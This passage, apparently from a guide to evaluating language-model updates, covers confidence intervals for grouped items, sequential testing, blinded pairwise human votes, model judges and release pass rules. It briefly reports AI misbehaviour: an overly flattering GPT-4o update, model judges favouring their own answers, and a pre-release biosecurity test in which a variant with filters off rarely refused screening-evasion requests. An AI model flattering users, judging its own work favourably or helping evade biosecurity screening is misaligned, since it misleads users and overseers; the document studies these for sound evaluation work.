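*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that an ordinary confidence interval can be much too narrow when test problems come in related groups. The experiment used a small Qwen model and GSM-Symbolic, which turns each of its templates into many versions of a school mathematics problem. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points. With ten versions of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. An ordinary 95% interval had about the same width in both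 cases, and in the second it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

The usual remedy is to resample whole groups in the bootstrap, but this works poorly when there are few groups. With ten templates, it raised coverage to 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, coverage was 53% with 40 tasks from two software projects and zero with all 40 from one project, because resampling a single group always returns the same group.

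Qiu instead estimated the correlation within groups from other data and widened the ordinary interval to match. On the concentrated designs, this brought coverage to 93% to 98%. For SWE-bench, public results from three to ten earlier systems were enough to plan a typical new evaluation. The method needs suitable earlier results, and it did not work well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

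Those figures are for the score of one model. In a paired comparison, a document's difficulty largely cancels out when it is hard for both models, so ρ for the differences will often be smaller than ρ for the scores. It could be large, though, if the new training helped with some documents and hurt with others. The team should estimate ρ from the differences. If the team is writing new items, two questions on each of 100 documents are safer than ten on each of 20.

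### When the normal approximation fails

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) wrote *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* partly in reply to Miller. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies treating the error in an average as normally distributed when there are many items, but they object that specialized tests often have only tens or hundreds. In their simulations, a nominal 95% interval for a single score contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, as were the usual intervals for groups and for paired differences.

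The formula fails most clearly for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model gets all 20 items right, its estimated standard error is zero, so the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which always stays between 0% and 100%, is 84% to 100% in this case.

A paired difference has the same problem when two models never disagree. Twenty items without a disagreement give an interval containing only zero, although the models might still differ on up to about 14% of the population. With fewer than six disagreements, a two-sided exact test cannot reach the 5% level even when one model wins them all.

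Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a prior assumption about the true scores and update it with the results. These intervals kept close to their nominal coverage in every setting, but the test favored them because the true scores in the main simulations came from the distribution the Bayesian method assumed. When the researchers changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones. For a team with 200 items, a Wilson or Bayesian interval suits a single score, and an exact or mid-p test suits a difference. With 1,000 items and 60 disagreements, the methods hardly differ.

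### Looking at results as they arrive

Running a large model on 1,000 items can be expensive, but checking the results along the way and stopping once the 95% interval excludes zero makes a false positive more likely. Each look gives the interval another opportunity to exclude zero by chance, and stopping then makes that error the final result. For two equally good models, ten evenly spaced looks raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 19%, and 100 looks raise it to 37%.

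Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and examined the ranking 200 times as results came in. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% made at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of items and check the result once. To allow for stopping early, a team can plan a few checks and use a stricter threshold at each. With five evenly spaced checks, requiring p < 0.016 every time keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%, and the worked example would just pass. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) reports that sequential testing with suitable stopping rules can cut computing by 80% when ranking models that handle images, if the user accepts an interval 2.5 points wide.

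Other tests stay valid however often the team checks the results. Khosravi and Huo base theirs on an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets a fixed fraction λ of the current sum on B for every item. The sum grows by a factor of 1 + λ when only B is right and shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ when only A is right. If B is no better than A, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance that the sum ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Because the best λ is unknown, Khosravi and Huo average over five gamblers with fractions from 0.03 to 0.5.

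For 40 wins and 20 losses, that average ends at about 9.3, whatever order the items came in. A team using this test would have to keep collecting items unless the average had passed 20 earlier, even though a single planned McNemar test on the same results is clearly significant. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a smaller difference between continuous monitoring and a fixed test on MMLU-Pro, where five of nine neighboring pairs in a ranking remained unresolved under continuous monitoring, compared with four under the fixed test.

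In return, the test can stop early when the difference is large. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, use a similar method to decide whether a new checkpoint belongs among the best few models in a pool. They stop running models whose position no longer matters to that decision. In pools of 15 models, their method needed 46% to 68% fewer model answers than Khosravi and Huo's method with its own rule for dropping models. But if the checkpoint is tied with another model at the cutoff, the test may never finish.

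Khosravi and Huo's guarantee, like the corrections for a winner's score, applies only when the list of models is fixed in advance, so it does not cover adaptive reuse.

### If the same items chose the winner

A paired interval is also centered too high if the team used the same items to choose B. Suppose B scored best of 50 equally good checkpoints on these 1,000 items, A is just as good, and any two of the models disagree on 60 items. B's expected lead would then be 1.2 points from luck alone, and the interval would lie entirely above zero about 31% of the time, instead of the usual 2.5%. Adding items would shrink the false lead and the interval in proportion, so the error rate would stay the same. The team needs fresh items or one of the corrections for reused ones.

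### When the interval contains zero

An interval that contains zero does not show that two systems perform equally well, as Chang and colleagues warned about their checkpoint comparisons. *VeriContest* (2026), which tests models on writing programs together with proofs that the programs work, found no significant difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at writing the proofs (p = 0.45) and gives the same warning. Even with 1,006 problems, the test could have missed a real difference of a point or two.

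To show that B is not much worse than A, the team has to set the largest loss it would accept and check that the interval excludes any larger loss. If A and B tied on 1,000 items and disagreed on 60, the interval would run from −1.5 to +1.5 points, which rules out a loss of 2 points but not a loss of 1. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 2,300 items. With only 200 items and the same rate of disagreement, the interval for a tie would include losses of up to 3.4 points, so "no significant difference" on a small test is very weak evidence that an update is safe.

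## Blinded human comparisons of responses

An answer key can show whether a model solved an equation, but not whether it wrote a good letter to a landlord. For requests like the letter, a team can show people two models' responses to the same prompt and ask which response is better.

People often detect differences between responses better by comparing them than by scoring each one on its own. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge answers to 30 legal tasks, which a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two answers, they chose the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored answers against an expert marking scheme, the one meant to be better scored higher only 54.2% of the time, with ties counting as half. Scoring also took longer, with a median of 4.7 minutes per evaluation, compared with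 1.9 minutes for comparisons.

Comparisons can also capture a standard that nobody has written down. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) asked ten researchers which of two crystals had the flatter electronic bands, a feature visible in a diagram of electron energies. They then compared the researchers' choices with a numerical score. If two experts each departed from the score on 20% of the pairs of crystals, independently of each other, they would disagree on 32%. Of the 45 pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less often than this kind of calculation predicts. The experts therefore departed from the score in the same direction, which random mistakes would not produce.

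### Setting up the comparison

Suppose the team wants to compare its frozen candidate, B, with the current assistant, A, on 400 prompts. It can run the test as follows:

1. Collect 400 prompts that played no part in development, worded as users would send them.
2. Have each model answer every prompt once, under the same settings.
3. Remove the models' names and show both responses in the same font and layout.
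4. For each prompt, let a random draw decide which response appears on the left.
5. Ask annotators, the people who vote, which response is better, and allow ties.
6. Give the key that links responses to models to someone who does not vote, and open it only after the last vote.

Collecting only one response per prompt stops anyone from picking B's best attempt, and using the same settings for both assistants keeps differences in settings from affecting the result. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, instead collected responses through ten companies' ordinary websites. Those responses are closer to what users see, but any difference between them may come from the websites' settings rather than the models. If B will ship with a new prompt or length limit, the team should test each assistant as users will receive it and describe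 the result as a comparison of the models together with their prompts and settings.

The team also has to decide in advance how to count a missing answer. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the model out of the ranking for that prompt and acknowledges that this may introduce selection bias. In a separate computer-scored test by Okabe and colleagues, a new way of generating crystals beat the old one in 83% of comparisons where both outputs were valid, but in only 75% when an invalid output counted as a loss. An empty reply is a bad response for the user, so the team should normally count it as a loss.

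Keeping the key closed prevents anyone from stopping the vote when B happens to be ahead. When Okabe and colleagues compared the two generators by eye, they did not look at any results until all the votes were in. They also repeated some comparisons without telling the rater, to measure how consistently the rater judged the same pair. The rater was one of the study's authors, though, and a team would do better to use raters with no stake in the result.

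### Which response goes on the left

Annotators might favor the response on the left. Let w be B's expected share of the votes if position had no effect, and let b be the share that a response gains on the left and loses on the right. If B always appears on the left, its expected share is

w + b.

If B appears on the left half the time, it is

½(w + b) + ½(w − b) = w.

If w is 50% and b is 3 points, the fixed order gives B 53% of the votes, and collecting more votes makes the team more confident in the wrong answer. Randomizing the order separately for each of 400 prompts will typically put B on the left about 190 to 210 times, which leaves an error of up to about 0.15 points. The team can remove that error by randomly choosing exactly 200 prompts on which B appears on the left.

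Showing the two responses in random order keeps position bias from favoring either model, but the bias still makes a real difference look smaller. If annotators pick the left response without reading on 20% of prompts, a model that wins 60% of the remaining votes gets only 58% overall.

In large collections of human votes, the average effect of position seems to be small. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website that works much like Chatbot Arena. The model listed first won 49.94% of them. They say this even split is consistent with the dataset's balanced construction, so it may be weaker evidence than a sample this large would normally provide. In the human votes used by *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people also chose the second response almost exactly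 half the time when the order was random.

The order in which two responses appear can affect individual verdicts even when neither position is favored on average, because the effects can cancel. In two experiments in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a language model compared pairs of statements in both orders. Its verdict changed with the order on 8.5% of pairs in one experiment and 8.8% in the other, although in one of the two experiments it showed almost no average preference for either position. When the researchers repeated identical requests, the model chose the same winner 98.6% of the time, so randomness in its answers explains only a small part of those changes.

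Showing each pair of responses in both orders reveals which verdicts depend on position, but it uses two votes per prompt. A person who sees the same pair again may remember their first vote, so the reversed copy should go to someone else. If two people agree on about two thirds of pairs between evenly matched models, their votes have a correlation of about one third, and two votes on one prompt give only about as much information as 1.5 votes on separate prompts. With 800 human votes, it is therefore more precise to test 800 prompts, each with its responses in a random order, than 400 prompts in both orders. For a language-model judge, the second order takes little extra compute and is usually worth having.

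### What happens when people see the names

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) measured how much a label can change a preference. They asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given literary style. One passage was from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, and the other was from GPT-4.

| Labels shown | Share choosing the GPT-4 passage |
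|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

The passages were the same in all three conditions, so the 13.7-point difference between correct and swapped labels came from the labels alone. That is more than three times the 4 points by which a model that wins 54% of its comparisons exceeds an even split. However, these labels contrasted a human author with an AI, and the labels "old version" and "new version" might have a smaller effect.

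A smaller study, *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), found no effect of blinding. Five physicians rated AI responses to medical questions, first knowing the source and later without knowing it, and the median rating was 4 out of 5 both times. But the physicians rated different questions in the two stages and had questioned the models personally only in the first, so the study could have missed an effect of the names. Hiding names takes almost no effort, and the risk of leaving them visible is well documented.

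### Responses that give the model away

Removing names does little to hide who wrote a response if the writing style is distinctive. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared physicians' and ChatGPT 3.5's answers to 70 questions about medicines. They put the answers in random order and deleted sentences in which the chatbot identified itself. The three evaluators still identified the chatbot's answer for 69, 70 and 70 of the questions. Its answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians', and this difference alone may have been enough to identify them.

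Two versions of the same assistant are usually harder to tell apart than a chatbot and a doctor. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, three cancer specialists rated five language models after the researchers removed names and formatting, and none reported recognizing a model. But if a new version uses far more headings than the old one, raters might easily spot it after a few prompts.

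It is better to keep the formatting in the main comparison, because users will see it. Stripping out the headings, as that study did, or rewriting all responses to a standard length would test a product that nobody is going to release. The team can repeat the test in plain text on some of the prompts. If B's lead disappears in plain text, the lead depends on presentation.

A response may also contain the model's name. In *MedBot vs RealDoc*, four of one model's answers included a statement that an AI had written them, and the researchers left those answers out to keep the study blind. Leaving out four answers does little harm, but if many of B's responses identify it and are left out, the remaining prompts may no longer be typical. Replacing the name with a neutral word keeps the prompt in the test. The team should apply the same replacement rule to both models and should not ask for a new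 response, because that would give one model a second attempt.

Blinding is harder when annotators already know the new version. An engineer who has used B for a month may recognize its style and want it to win. Editing the responses cannot fully prevent this, so the team should recruit annotators who have not worked with either version, or at least analyze insiders' votes separately.

### Checking whether the blinding worked

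Krichevsky and colleagues could not have reported that their blinding had failed without asking the evaluators to identify the chatbot's answers. A team can run the same check by asking annotators, after they vote, which response they think came from the new version. If the annotators are purely guessing, they will be right about half the time, normally between 45% and 55% on 400 prompts. Asking them directly is more informative than relying on them to volunteer a suspicion, which the cancer specialists could have done.

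Annotators can guess correctly without a leak, because they may assume that the new version is better and name the response they preferred. If B wins 54% of the votes, that habit alone makes 54% of the guesses correct. In the medicines study, the evaluators preferred the physician's answer in 97% to 100% of cases and identified the chatbot in nearly all of them, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether they disliked the answers because they recognized the chatbot or recognized it because the answers were poor. They reported factual errors in 33% to 56% of the chatbot's answers and 6% to 17% of the physicians', which suggests a real difference in quality, but the blinding had failed for those judgments too.

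To separate the two explanations, the team can ask a second group to guess which version produced each response, without voting on quality. The team should first show them a few labeled examples from each version, since people who have never seen either have little basis for guessing. If this group is right 75% of the time, people can recognize the model by its style. People's accuracy at such tasks is hard to predict. *Confidence without consensus?* reviews attempts by medical and academic reviewers to tell AI-written text from human writing, and the results range from near-total failure to reasonable accuracy.

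The team can also test its procedure by entering A twice under different hidden labels, much as Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of one model to Arena. The two copies' responses are generated independently by the same model, so neither copy should win by more than chance allows. A clear winner would point to a fault in the procedure, such as a file name that annotators can see.

### Length, formatting and confident tone

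Blinding hides which model wrote a response but not how the response is presented. Zilinskas and colleagues estimated how several presentation features relate to winning a vote on Compar:IA. For each feature, the table shows how much a response's odds of winning rise when it exceeds the other response by one standard deviation, after adjusting for which models wrote them.

| Feature | Considered alone | With other formatting | With all measured features |
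|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

The figures shrink from left to right because long responses also tend to have more headings, lists and bold text, which makes it hard to attribute the effect to any one of these features. For two otherwise even models, an 11% increase in the odds means winning 52.6% of votes, and a 19% increase means 54.3%. A modest difference in the use of bold could therefore accompany a lead as large as many that teams hope to find between versions.

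The association with bold was much weaker when the user had written more than one message before voting (3.1%) than after a single message (15.8%). Users chose whether to continue, so the difference may reflect the kinds of conversation involved. It is still a reason to include longer conversations if users often have them.

Yang and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of length by experiment. In their legal tasks, the answer meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. For 300 pairs, they kept the excellent answer and generated a new, longer version of the weaker one. The same lawyers then preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

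The algebra is the same as for left and right. If Q is the advantage of better quality and L the advantage of being longer, then

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

which gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0. About two thirds of the original lead therefore went with length. The calculation assumes that regenerating the weaker answer changed nothing but its length, which is doubtful, because a longer legal answer may also cover more of the law.

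Some people want longer responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued with how they rated responses. Length influenced the ratings most, although the survey did not mention it. In written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for more length or detail, and 7% asked for less. Participants who more often asked for shorter responses also rewarded length less in their ratings, so part of the effect seems to reflect a genuine preference.

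Evidence on confident tone is less direct. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their own decisions was about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when an AI adviser expressed high certainty. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes the opposite reaction in another setting. Neither experiment had people choose between a confident response and a cautious one, so neither shows how much tone would affect a preference vote. The team could test this by rewriting some responses in a more cautious tone while keeping the content the same.

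### Adjusting the result for style

With enough votes, an analyst can estimate which model people would prefer if both wrote in the same style. For two models and one feature, such as length, the calculation fits

log odds that B wins = α + γ × (B's length − A's length).

Here γ measures how strongly votes follow length, and α is B's advantage when the lengths are equal. Ranking sites use a version with a strength parameter for each model and several style features. But if B's responses are almost always longer than A's, few pairs have similar lengths, so α depends heavily on the assumed form of the equation.

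Adjustment can change a ranking a great deal. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all their measured features, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, and Mistral Large 2512, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 33.

Adjusting a ranking for formatting may not make it more accurate. If people vote for bold text regardless of content, the adjustment removes a bias, but if better models also organize their responses better, it removes part of their real advantage. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted and unadjusted rankings with seven capability tests that do not use votes. The adjustment slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, though each difference could be due to chance. They recommend publishing both rankings. For a release decision, the unadjusted result describes what people chose, and the adjusted result helps explain those choices.

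### Counting votes and ties

If B wins 216 of 400 votes, its win rate is 54%, with a standard error of √(0.54 × 0.46/400) = 2.5 points. The 95% interval runs from 49% to 59%, so the models might be equally good. The team would need about 1,200 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 54%.

Ties add information because they show where annotators saw no difference. Suppose the 400 votes are 168 wins for B, 136 losses and 96 ties. The team could report any of these:

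| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Net preference (wins minus losses) | +8.0 points | −0.5 to 16.5 |
| Win rate, ties as half a win | 54.0% | 49.7% to 58.3% |
| Win rate, ties left out | 55.3% | 49.7% to 60.9% |

The net preference uses the same formula as a paired difference in accuracy, with ties in place of the items on which both models do equally well. Leaving ties out measures a model's share of the decided votes, which can make a small advantage look large. If B wins 13 votes in 100, loses 7 and ties 80, it has a 65% win rate without ties but a net preference of 6 points. Okabe and colleagues excluded ties from their main result and registered a second analysis that counted each tie as half a win. A team can report results with and without ties if, before anyone sees the votes, it chooses which result will decide the release.

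Forcing annotators to choose makes the result less precise. People who see no difference have to guess, which leaves the expected win rate at 54% but widens the interval from ±4.3 points to ±4.9. Forcing a choice also gives length and position more influence over the pairs where annotators see no difference in content.

### Many votes from few people

The intervals above assume independent votes, but one annotator's votes tend to resemble each other. Someone who likes short responses will favor the more concise model again and again. The formula for items from a shared source applies here too. With 20 annotators giving 50 votes each and a correlation of 0.05 between votes by the same person, 1,000 votes are worth

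1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.05) = 290

independent ones. A 54% win rate would then have an interval from 48% to 60%, instead of 51% to 57% if the team ignored the grouping.

Recruiting more annotators helps far more than asking the same ones for more votes. A hundred annotators giving ten votes each would provide the equivalent of 690 independent votes, enough for the interval to exclude 50%. Twenty annotators could never provide the equivalent of more than 400, however many votes each gave.

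The correlation between votes by the same annotator can be higher than 0.05. Yang and colleagues' 300 repeated comparisons came from only 12 lawyers. The preference for the excellent answer fell by 26.7 points, and resampling whole annotators gave an interval of 11 to 41 points. If all the votes had been independent, the interval would have been about 19 to 34 points. A correlation of around 0.1 would explain the wider interval, as would a smaller correlation combined with uneven workloads.

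Measurements of how strictly people grade are a poor substitute for this correlation. In the study of ten models by Aledhari and colleagues, differences between raters accounted for 9% of the variance in scores. But a strict rater gives both models lower scores, so the strictness cancels out when the two are compared. The correlation depends on how much people differ in their preference for B over A, which the team has to estimate from its own votes. Nobody can estimate this from Compar:IA's published data, because they do not identify users.

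### When annotators disagree

A win rate of 50% can mean that nobody sees a difference, that B is better on half the prompts, or that half the annotators consistently prefer B. These cases call for different decisions, and the team can tell them apart by giving some prompts to several annotators. If B is better on certain prompts, annotators will agree with each other on those prompts. If tastes differ, each annotator will tend to prefer the same checkpoint across prompts.

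In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026), 28 professionals judged AI-made images, videos and web pages with the models' names hidden. They agreed more about whether an output followed the instructions than about how attractive it was. One reviewer called an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap. More careful voting would not resolve such a difference in taste, and an average would hide it.

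Teams often remove annotators who disagree with the rest. Okabe and colleagues excluded annotators from part of their training data if their agreement with others was below 75% over at least 30 comparisons, which removed one person. Such a rule can catch people who click at random, but it can also remove people with a minority taste that many users share. Repeating some comparisons without telling annotators is a safer check, because a careful annotator with unusual preferences will still mostly give the same answer both times.

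### When a language model can judge

A language-model judge can compare thousands of pairs overnight. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* found that three model judges agreed with human choices about 70% of the time. People also disagree with each other. In the legal study, a lawyer's choice of quality level matched the majority of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases. Model judges may therefore agree with people about as often as another person would, although the two figures come from different tasks.

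Even unbiased errors make a judge much less sensitive to small differences. Suppose people prefer B on 54% of prompts and the judge agrees with them on 70%, with errors that favor neither model. The judge will choose B on 0.54 × 0.70 + 0.46 × 0.30 = 51.6% of prompts. Detecting a lead of 1.6 points takes about six times as many prompts as detecting one of 4 points. A model judge can easily compare responses to that many prompts, but adding prompts does not correct for errors that favor one model.

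The order in which responses appear is one source of such errors, and it often affects model judges more than people. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, the judges picked whichever response came first in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in both orders for 4.2%. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that reversing the order changed the preferred summary in 24% to 53% of forced choices, depending on the judge and the set-up, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

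Judging each pair in both orders reveals verdicts that depend on the order. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model compare 1,200 pairs of research proposals written by four other models, and 250 pairs did not have the same winner in both orders. They counted each pair once, since treating the two orders as separate votes would double the apparent sample. Leaving out the 250 pairs or scoring them as ties gave the same ranking.

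Hiding names does not stop a model judge from favoring its own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, eight judges favored their own answers by about 1.2 ranking places when all names were hidden, and revealing the names reduced this by less than a tenth of a place. In *PRIMEAPE*, nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model showed a self-preference of 5 to 11 points. Names should still be hidden, because false names shifted model judges' preferences by up to 50 points in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025). The judge should come from a different family than the models it compares, and it should not be the model whose grades served as the training reward.

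A model judge can reasonably stand in for people during development, when the team needs to discard clearly worse candidates. Before using it for a release decision, the team should check the judge against human votes on the same kind of prompts and on models as close in quality as the release candidates. Wang and colleagues had three people vote on 90 of their pairs. The human win rates were 80.5% for GPT-5.2, 77.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 23.3% for GLM-5 and 21.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The judge ranked the models in the same order. This is good evidence that the top two models are better than the bottom two, but 90 pairs are too few to confirm the order within the top two or within the bottom two.

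A less capable model can agree with human judges more closely than a more capable one does. In the legal study, the lawyers' ordering of the three quality levels had an average rank correlation of 0.611 with GPT-5.4-mini's ordering and 0.375 with that of the larger GPT-5.4.

### Preference is not correctness

Raters cannot penalize errors they do not notice. In the medicines study, the specialist with 23 years of experience found factual errors in 39 of the chatbot's 70 answers, while a physician with four years of experience found them in 23 answers. Annotators with no medical training would probably have found fewer. Ben Shitrit and colleagues found that physicians' satisfaction did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature a response cited.

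A preferred response can be more dangerous. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that clinical responses that won pairwise comparisons were longer, and that more-preferred responses tended to score lower on safety-critical criteria. People may also reward agreement with their own views. This risk became public in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update. A win in a blinded comparison therefore cannot replace a test of accuracy or safety, and a strong preference result should not offset a failure on either.

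### Choosing among variants by votes

Blinding also doesn't prevent selection overfitting. Suppose the team has ten variants that are exactly as good as A and compares each with A on 400 prompts, with perfect blinding and no ties. Each win rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, so if the errors are independent, the highest of the ten win rates will average about 53.8% by luck alone, almost the 54% in the example.

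The team needs new votes to measure how much people prefer the winner, as with private variants on Chatbot Arena, and it should collect them on new prompts. Using new annotators as well guards against choosing a variant that won because it suited the first group's tastes.

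## Deciding on a release

The team used the development scores to choose its candidate, B, so the remaining evidence for the release decision is the locked set and the blinded votes. In the earlier examples, B beat the current assistant, A, by 2 points on 1,000 locked items (95% interval 0.5 to 3.5) and had a net preference of +8 in blinded votes on 400 prompts (−0.5 to 16.5). Whether B should replace A depends on the pass rule, a condition for release that the team writes down before testing.

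### Three kinds of pass rule

A pass rule can require B to be better than A, to be worse than A by no more than a set margin, or to score above a fixed threshold. B's results pass some of these rules and fail others.

| Rule | Requirement for the 95% interval | Locked accuracy | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than A | Entirely above zero | Pass | Fail |
| Not worse than A by more than 3 points | Entirely above −3 | Pass | Pass |
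| Accuracy above 80% | B's own interval entirely above 80% | Fail | |

B fails the last rule even though it scored 82%, because the interval for its own score starts at 79.6%. The team could instead pass any candidate with a measured score of at least 80%. A candidate with a true score of 79% would then pass about one time in five.

An update meant to improve the assistant's answers should have to beat A. If the update is meant to make the assistant cheaper to run, or to fix one dangerous fault, developers need only show that the other answers haven't become much worse. A fixed threshold is useful when A may not be good enough. For example, if A gives dangerous medical advice too often, a candidate that does so equally often should not pass.

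How large a margin users would accept depends on what else the update brings, but a small one takes a lot of items. Suppose the team accepts a 5% chance of passing an update that is worse by exactly the margin m, and wants an equally good update to pass 80% of the time. If the two models disagree on a fraction q of the items, the number of items is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × q/m².

With disagreement on 6% of items, a margin of 3 points requires about 410 items, 2 points requires 930 and 1 point requires 3,700. A team with 200 locked items and 12% disagreement needs a margin of 6 points, which is probably a bigger loss than it would want to accept.

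Margins also allow a slow decline. With 1,000 items, 6% disagreement and a margin of 3 points, an update that is truly 1.5 points worse passes about 60% of the time. Six such updates in a row would add up to a 9-point decline, even though each passed a comparison with the one before it. Sunaryono notes that the literature on approving medical devices calls this "bio-creep". The team can catch it by also comparing each candidate with one fixed older release.

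### Joint rules

A release usually depends on several results, and the team has to say how they combine. If B must meet every requirement, the team doesn't need a stricter significance level for each one. If B truly falls short on one requirement, it can pass only by being lucky on that one, which happens at most 5% of the time no matter how many other requirements there are. However, requiring B to meet them all makes good candidates fail more often. A candidate with an 80% chance of meeting each of five independent requirements has only a 33% chance of meeting all five.

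If meeting any one of the requirements is enough for release, a useless update is more likely to pass. When tested on five independent measures, each at the 5% level, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one.

Combining all the measures into one weighted score lets a strong result on one make up for a poor result on another. That may be acceptable for style and brevity, but not for safety.

If the team had required B to beat A in both accuracy and preference, B would have failed, because the interval for net preference extends down to −0.5. If the team had required better accuracy and a net preference no worse than −5, B would have passed on the same results. Both rules are reasonable, so someone who sees the results first can choose the rule that gives the answer they want.

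### Retries

After such a near miss, the team will be tempted to collect another 400 votes, or to train a little more and test again. If a useless update passes a test 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts passes is

1 − 0.95^k,

which is 23% for five attempts, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

Fresh items for each attempt prevent the team from fitting its candidates to the old ones, but they don't reduce the 40%, because that figure already assumes the independence that fresh items provide. The team also needs a limit on attempts or a stricter level for each.

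To keep the overall chance near 5% over ten attempts, the team can test each one at 0.5%. On 1,000 items with 6% disagreement, B's measured lead would then have to exceed 2.0 points instead of 1.3. Keeping the same chance of detecting a real improvement takes about 1.9 times as many items. A team that doesn't know how many attempts it will make can use 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and keep halving, since the levels never total more than 5%. A limit of three attempts at 1.7% each is simpler, and it makes the team stop and ask why its candidates keep failing.

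The effect of retries depends on what share of candidates are real improvements. If one in five is a real improvement and the test detects 80% of those, 20% of the updates that pass at the 5% level are useless. If only one in twenty is a real improvement, 54% of the passing updates are useless. Testing at the 0.5% level on the same number of items would lower that 54% to about 17%, but would detect fewer than half of the real improvements.

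When a test prompts a specific repair, a retry on the same test is a development result. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone misuse biology, describes such a case in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early variant of OpenAI's model, with its separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the same task. The repair was clearly worth making, and variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. But because the benchmark had prompted the change, a different set of dangerous requests would be better evidence that the model now refuses in general.

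### BRIDGE as an automatic rule

A team that frequently updates a model may prefer to decide on releases by a fixed procedure, such as Sunaryono's BRIDGE, rather than in a meeting. BRIDGE accepts an update only if the lower bound on its gain over the old model exceeds a set minimum. It counts an equally good update as a false improvement, because replacing a working model has its own costs and risks.

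The table gives the percentage of accepted updates that were false improvements. The simple rule accepts any measured gain.

| Collection | Simple rule | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 19.1 | 1.1 |
| Synthetic tasks | 20.7 | 1.7 |
| 12 clinical tasks | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| 39 supporting datasets | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| 14 OpenML datasets | 25.6 | 1.0 |

The average real gain per accepted update was 1.8 to 3.1 times as large as under the simple rule. Part of that increase comes from rejecting updates with small gains, some of which were real. The clinical result is the least certain because the 12 tasks came from only six sources. When Sunaryono treated the sources as the unit of analysis, the interval for the reduction no longer excluded zero.

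Sunaryono fixed BRIDGE's seven settings, including the minimum gain, during development and used them unchanged on every task, so nobody could loosen the rule to favor a particular update. Sunaryono also wrote down each plan and computed its hash before the run, but no outside registry confirmed the dates.

The guarantee applies to the procedure as a whole: Sunaryono puts a 95% upper limit of 5.5% on the share of false improvements among accepted updates. Any particular update may still be a false improvement, and the version finally chosen using all the data may differ from those BRIDGE evaluated. For a conventional prediction model with one clear measure of quality, BRIDGE is a good way to handle routine updates. A team releasing an assistant should still test the exact version that users will get, because a version that is better on average can have a rare and serious fault.

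### Rare failures

A model can pass every prompt in a safety test and still be unsafe. If it fails on a fraction p of prompts, its chance of passing n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. A model that fails on 1% of prompts therefore has a 4.9% chance of passing a 300-prompt test without a failure. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
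|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

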